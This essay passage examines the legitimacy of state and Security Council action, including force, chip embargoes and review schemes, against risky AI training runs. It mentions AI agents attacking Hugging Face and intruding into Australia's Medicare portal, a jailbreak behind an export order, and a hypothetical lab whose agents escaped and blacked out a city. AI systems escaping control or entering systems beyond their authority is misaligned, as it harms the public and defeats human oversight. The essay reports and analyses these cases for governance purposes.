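- **Consent:** have the affected states accepted both the rules and whoever applies them?
- **Fair procedure:** does somebody impartial examine the evidence and hear both sides?
- **Equal treatment:** would a similar project in another country get the same response?
- **Accountability:** do those who decide answer for their mistakes?
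- **Results:** does the arrangement prevent more harm than there would be without it?

The more a state decides for other people, the better its action needs to do on these tests. A country that stops selling its own chips decides mainly about its own trade, whereas one that bombs a data centre decides for everyone who works there, lives nearby or depends on it.

Any government can use the Kosovo Commission's formula to call its own illegal act legitimate. In April 2000 the Group of 77, which represented 133 developing countries, rejected the "so-called 'right' of humanitarian intervention", and Vladimir Putin cited Kosovo when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. To limit misuse of the formula, the Commission proposed strict conditions, including that the abuses be severe and the method likely to end them, and urged states to write these conditions into law. This approach works best when outsiders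 can see the harm, as they could when refugees fled Kosovo. They would have similar evidence if a model were shutting down hospitals, but not if a training run had yet to start.

### The enforcer as judge

States that act individually can cite broad consent to the general rules. Nearly all governments accept that an injured state may take countermeasures, and the UN Charter calls self-defence an "inherent right". But no state has agreed to let a rival decide whether it has broken those rules. A state that enforces them individually rules on its own accusation, even though it may run a competing AI laboratory.

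Another weakness of individual responses is unequal treatment. Tonga has the same legal right as the United States to stop selling AI chips, but it has no chips to sell. A reckless laboratory in a small country is therefore far more likely to face pressure than an equally reckless one in California.

A state that takes an unjustified countermeasure owes compensation, but often no court can order it to pay. Even if a court rules against it, the state may not pay. After the International Court of Justice ruled for Nicaragua in 1986, the United States refused to pay reparations and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

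Still, it would be hard to justify telling a people in danger to wait for a deadlocked Security Council. Few governments would have joined the UN if the Council's members could oblige a state to accept its own destruction by failing to agree. This is a strong argument for self-defence against a present or imminent danger, but it is much weaker when the danger is only predicted.

Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, accepted in his 2004 Oxford lecture *When is it right to fight?* that a threat could be real without being imminent and that the UN Security Council could authorise force against it. He objected to letting one state make that decision, because every other state could then claim the same right, including rivals in the Middle East and Asia.

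### The exempt members of the Security Council

The Council has a strong claim to formal consent, since all 193 UN members have accepted the Charter, which obliges them to carry out the Council's decisions. But they had little say over the veto. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, the American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft Charter to show smaller countries what rejecting the veto would mean. Nearly three-quarters of today's members joined later and had to accept the Charter as it stood.

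The Council's procedure is fairer than a state's own judgement, because several governments must agree and a state in a dispute may take part in the discussion without a vote. But Buchanan and Keohane rate it poorly on openness and accountability. Members do their most important bargaining in secret, and no court has general authority to review the outcome. Buchanan and Keohane concede that the great powers might never reach agreement in public.

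The Council does worst on equal treatment. The Global Governance Forum (2024) observes that the Charter ensures the Council will never authorise action against any of its five permanent members. Two of them, the United States and China, host the leading AI developers. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, and France, where Mistral is based, are also exempt. The Council could order Kenya to stop a training run while an American laboratory carried out one ten times as large.

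There is a serious defence of this inequality. *The Preventive Use of Force* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2004) quotes the political scientist Inis Claude, who likened the veto to a fuse in an electrical circuit. When the great powers clash, it is safer for the Council to stop working than to start a war between them. This is a good reason not to authorise an attack on a nuclear power, but it hardly justifies letting that power block an inspection or a request for information, which would not start a war.

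Buchanan and Keohane nevertheless judge the Council legitimate, chiefly because careful studies find that UN peacekeeping does more good than harm. They are more troubled by its failures to act, as in Rwanda in 1994, and conclude that it does not have an unconditional, exclusive right to decide on force. Many others seem to agree. According to The Japan Times' *Intervention based on rules* (2005), an international commission that consulted people around the world found a strong consensus that the Council's approval was better than any alternative, but very few people thought it necessary in every case. The commission was asking about massacres, however, and governments might be less willing to bypass the Council over dangerous AI.

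### Safety controls or denial of technology?

Many developing countries suspect that rules about dangerous AI will keep them from getting useful AI. ETV Bharat reports that in November 2026 India's ambassador complained to the Council about "technology denial" and said the Global South should not be a mere consumer with no say in how others develop and regulate AI. He linked this to India's demand for a larger Council with new permanent members.

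India has experience of such controls. In the 1980s it wanted a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting, but the United States feared that India would use it for weapons research and would sell only a less powerful model. India then built its own supercomputer, the PARAM, by 1991. The American fear had some basis, since India had tested a nuclear device in 1974, but Indian officials had good reason to remember that a safety control had also held their country back.

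Few developing countries have had any part in writing the rules for AI. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, cites a UN study of prominent international efforts to govern AI, which found that seven rich countries belonged to all of them and more than a hundred states belonged to none. Chesterman also notes that many people in developing countries worry less about misuse of AI than about "missed uses".

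One way to judge whether a control is really about safety is to ask whether it depends on the danger or on the user's nationality. The June 2026 order that cut off foreign nationals from two Anthropic models does badly by this standard, because an American criminal could have used the jailbreak that worried officials as easily as a foreign criminal could. By contrast, a rule that required developers everywhere to pass the same test before a large training run would be hard to call technology denial.

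Equal treatment could mean supervised access to a model's harmless uses, such as medicine and farming, for any country that accepts the controls. If the model can also help design a pathogen, equal treatment cannot extend to sharing its weights, because each new copy adds to the danger. Baker thinks poorer countries also need a voice in designing the controls, since they would share the harm from an escaped system but may get the least benefit from AI. Without that voice, a small group's agreement might not last and other countries might refuse to join.

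### Five questions before using force

After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked a group of senior statesmen and women, including Evans, how the UN should deal with new threats. The group, called the High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, reported in December 2004. It wanted force to be both legal and legitimate, and proposed five criteria that the Security Council should always consider before authorising force. The table applies these criteria to two AI cases.

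| Criterion | Question | A model is shutting down hospitals | Experts disagree about a planned training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of threat | Is the harm clear and grave enough to justify force? | Yes | Grave, but not clear |
| Proper purpose | Is the main aim to stop the threat? | Probably | Doubtful if the attackers have rival laboratories |
| Last resort | Are there good grounds to think that nothing milder will work? | Yes, if the home state will not switch the model off | No, while talks or chip controls might work |
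| Proportional means | Is this the least force that would be enough? | Yes, if it hits only the servers running the model | Perhaps, if it hits only one data centre |
| Balance of consequences | Is success reasonably likely, and would acting probably be no worse than doing nothing? | It depends on whether copies exist elsewhere | Nobody knows |

The Panel left preventive force entirely to the Council. If one state could use it alone, the Panel wrote, all could.

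Critics can reply that the criteria leave the decision with the same fifteen governments and the same five vetoes. A permanent member that wants to protect an ally's laboratory can always say that force is not yet the last resort. The Panel called the veto anachronistic but saw no practical way to remove it. It did not expect the criteria to produce automatic agreement, but hoped they would make consensus more likely and give states less reason to bypass the Council. It also suggested an "indicative vote", in which members would publicly declare their positions before the formal vote and no veto would apply.

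Adopting the Panel's five criteria would not have overcome a determined veto, but a government that had to apply them each time would find it harder to treat an ally's laboratory differently from a rival's. At the 2005 World Summit, governments accepted a responsibility to protect people from genocide and similar crimes but did not adopt the criteria. An AI coalition could still adopt them for itself, as the Panel wanted individual states to do.

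### A duty to prevent

In *A Duty to Prevent*, the American foreign policy scholars Feinstein and Slaughter (2004) thought that states intervened too late under the existing rules. They proposed that states should have a collective duty to stop governments "without internal checks on their power" from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. They argued that such governments are more dangerous because no opposition can restrain them and outsiders may discover their plans too late, and they criticized the Non-Proliferation Treaty for treating North Korea the same way as Norway.

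The duty would shift the burden of proof from the suspicious states to the suspected one. States would act early and mostly without force, using measures such as incentives, trade limits and the prosecution of individual leaders. The Security Council would be the preferred enforcer. If it could not agree, the next choice would be the regional organisation closest to the threat, and then a broader one such as NATO. Single states and informal coalitions could act only after trying these options in good faith.

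The most damaging reply was *Uneasy Bedfellows* by Evans (2004), who had co-chaired the commission that devised the responsibility to protect. He objected that the duty judged governments by what they are rather than what they do. He also thought it required too little proof, and that the less imminent the threat and the weaker the evidence, the more international support an enforcer should need. He wanted rules that treated Norway and North Korea alike in law, because some states would always reject rules that did not.

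Feinstein and Slaughter had partly anticipated this. They wrote that open societies would remain bound by the same weapons treaties, and that gun laws also place stricter limits on people with criminal records. But people get criminal records for what they have done, so the comparison supports Evans. In *The duty to prevent*, Slaughter later compared intervention to a police search, which requires a warrant. A state should likewise establish that an operation is legal before it begins. This partly answers the worries about proof and unauthorised force, but not the one about unequal rules.

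For AI, Feinstein and Slaughter's duty would apply to the wrong governments. It targets closed societies, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face and entered Australia's Medicare portal came from OpenAI, a company in an open society. Feinstein and Slaughter also said that, for practical reasons, the duty would not apply to China, so it would exclude both of the leading home states of AI companies. Openness did not prevent the Medicare intrusion, but it helped afterwards, when Australian politicians could question OpenAI's managers in public.

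The idea of shifting the burden of proof is worth keeping. States could require any laboratory that refused outside tests to show that its next large training run was safe, whether or not its country's government was elected. An American company could face the same demand as a Chinese one.

### Answering for force before and after

In 2004, Buchanan and Keohane proposed a way to hold states accountable both for using preventive force and for opposing it. A state that wanted to use such force would sign a contract with a diverse group of other states, present its evidence to the Security Council, and agree in advance to let an impartial body investigate afterwards. If the investigators found that the state had misled others or used too much force, it would face penalties. If they found that it had been right, the states that had opposed it could face penalties instead. If the Council blocked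 a proposal, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar procedures.

Suppose a laboratory in a country without nuclear weapons plans to start a large training run in 60 days. Its AI agents have twice escaped during tests, and once they blacked out a neighbouring city. The government refuses to intervene. Canada and five other states want to destroy the data centre.

**Evidence.** The six would have to show that the government was about to cause sudden and massive violations of human rights, which is how *Grasping neither war nor peace* (Banta, 2018) summarises the scheme's threshold. They might produce logs from the two escapes, the laboratory's plans and an outside estimate that the new model has a 30% chance of escaping and cutting power across the region. They would also have to explain why sanctions could not work within 60 days. To guarantee that they would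 pay if they were wrong, they could put money in escrow with a neutral party. If the data centre cost $15 billion, that would be a reasonable minimum.

The six would need nine votes in the Security Council and no veto to authorize the strike. Suppose they get eleven votes, but China vetoes the resolution and insists that the training run is safe. The six then persuade a coalition of democracies to back the strike. The coalition could not make the strike lawful under present law, so the scheme would either need a change in the law or lead to another intervention without Council authorization, like NATO's in Kosovo in 1999.

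If the six bombed the data centre and the investigators later found that the six had hidden tests showing the model was safe, they would lose the $15 billion and might owe the victims more. If the danger was as they had described, China and others that had voted no might have to pay part of the cost. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that the Council could agree beforehand to treat votes on the report and penalties as procedural, so that nine members could adopt them and no permanent member could veto them. The permanent members would have to accept this first, since they have long claimed a veto over whether a question is procedural.

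The review would be harder than one about chemical weapons, because investigators can search a country for shells but not for what an unfinished model would have done. They would have to judge whether the evidence supported the estimate at the time, since a 30% estimate would not be wrong just because the model turned out to be harmless. The bombing might destroy that evidence, so the contract should require the attackers to save the test logs and, if they can do so safely, a copy of the model for experts to examine on isolated computers.

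Banta reports the historian Richard Tuck's view that such a body would need something close to the authority of a world government to punish a powerful state. Buchanan replies that states would submit to review because they want allies and credibility. States also have a financial incentive to submit. Buchanan and Keohane note that other countries paid about 80% of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Security Council had approved, while the United States was paying over 80% of the cost of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the Council had not approved. The United States invaded anyway, so this incentive is not always strong enough.

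*Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005) raises the moral objection that Buchanan and Keohane do not show why a state that has attacked nobody is liable to be attacked. Buchanan's later answer, as Banta describes it, is that a state may defend itself against those who wrongfully impose a dire risk. The government in the example would be liable on this view because it knows about the escapes and lets the laboratory continue, but a careful government would not be liable just for winning the AI race.

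Banta himself criticises the scheme for neglecting what happens after a war. He imagines the 2003 invasion of Iraq under its rules and concludes that they would not have done enough to limit the harm that followed. That is a convincing objection to overthrowing a government. Destroying one data centre would not require an occupation, though the harm could be just as great if the home state retaliated and a war began.

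The scheme offers better procedure and accountability than unilateral action, and it limits the harm from a bad veto better than the present Security Council does. MIRI's draft agreement on superintelligence also provides for review after an attack, but under that agreement the United States or China could block the finding. Neither design could do much about a nuclear power that refused to take part.

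### Democracies and chipmakers

A coalition of democracies would have some advantages over a single state. Brookings' *Preventive war a useful tool* argues that elected governments have more legitimacy when they decide together than when one decides alone, and that a state unable to persuade its fellow democracies should reconsider, as the United States should have done over Iraq. The possibility of a coalition decision might also push the Security Council to act sooner.

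But voters hold their leaders to account for harm at home much more than for harm abroad. China and Russia would probably see the coalition as a hostile alliance. Buchanan and Keohane had become sceptical of the idea by their later article, partly for this reason. Alienating China could be especially harmful in the case of AI, since China's cooperation is essential to any global limit.

Adding more states to a collective response would make it more legitimate only up to a point. Friends of Europe's *Kosovo 25 years on* asks whether an intervention becomes legitimate with the support of a simple majority of UN members or of two-thirds. No threshold can settle this, because a hundred governments that had seen no evidence would add less legitimacy than ten that had examined the AI model and had no laboratories of their own to protect.

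A coalition of chip-producing states would need less authority, because it could refuse to sell its own products without claiming a right to use force. Its core might be the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which are all democracies but together have only about 7% of the world's population. If they controlled nearly all the advanced chips, they could decide which other countries developed AI by refusing to sell. They would also profit from keeping competitors out.

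Such a coalition would be more legitimate than one state acting alone if it applied the same published safety limits to its members' laboratories, including American ones. The accused country should see as much of the evidence as safety allows and have a chance to reply. Experts from outside the coalition should review each embargo, and any country that accepts the limits should be able to join and buy chips. Without these conditions, India's current accusation against individual states would also apply to the five states acting together.

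Buchanan and Keohane prefer an arrangement in which a state chooses in advance who may intervene on its territory. They designed it to protect fragile democracies from coups and atrocities, but governments could adapt it for data centres. A small country that hosts foreign companies' servers might let three neighbours disconnect them if a model escaped and the country's own officials could not stop it. The host would have consented to both the rule and the enforcers, and it could cancel the arrangement later. The countries most likely to sign would be those that could not contain an escaped model alone. The United States and China, whose laboratories are most likely to produce one, would have the least reason to let other states disconnect their servers.
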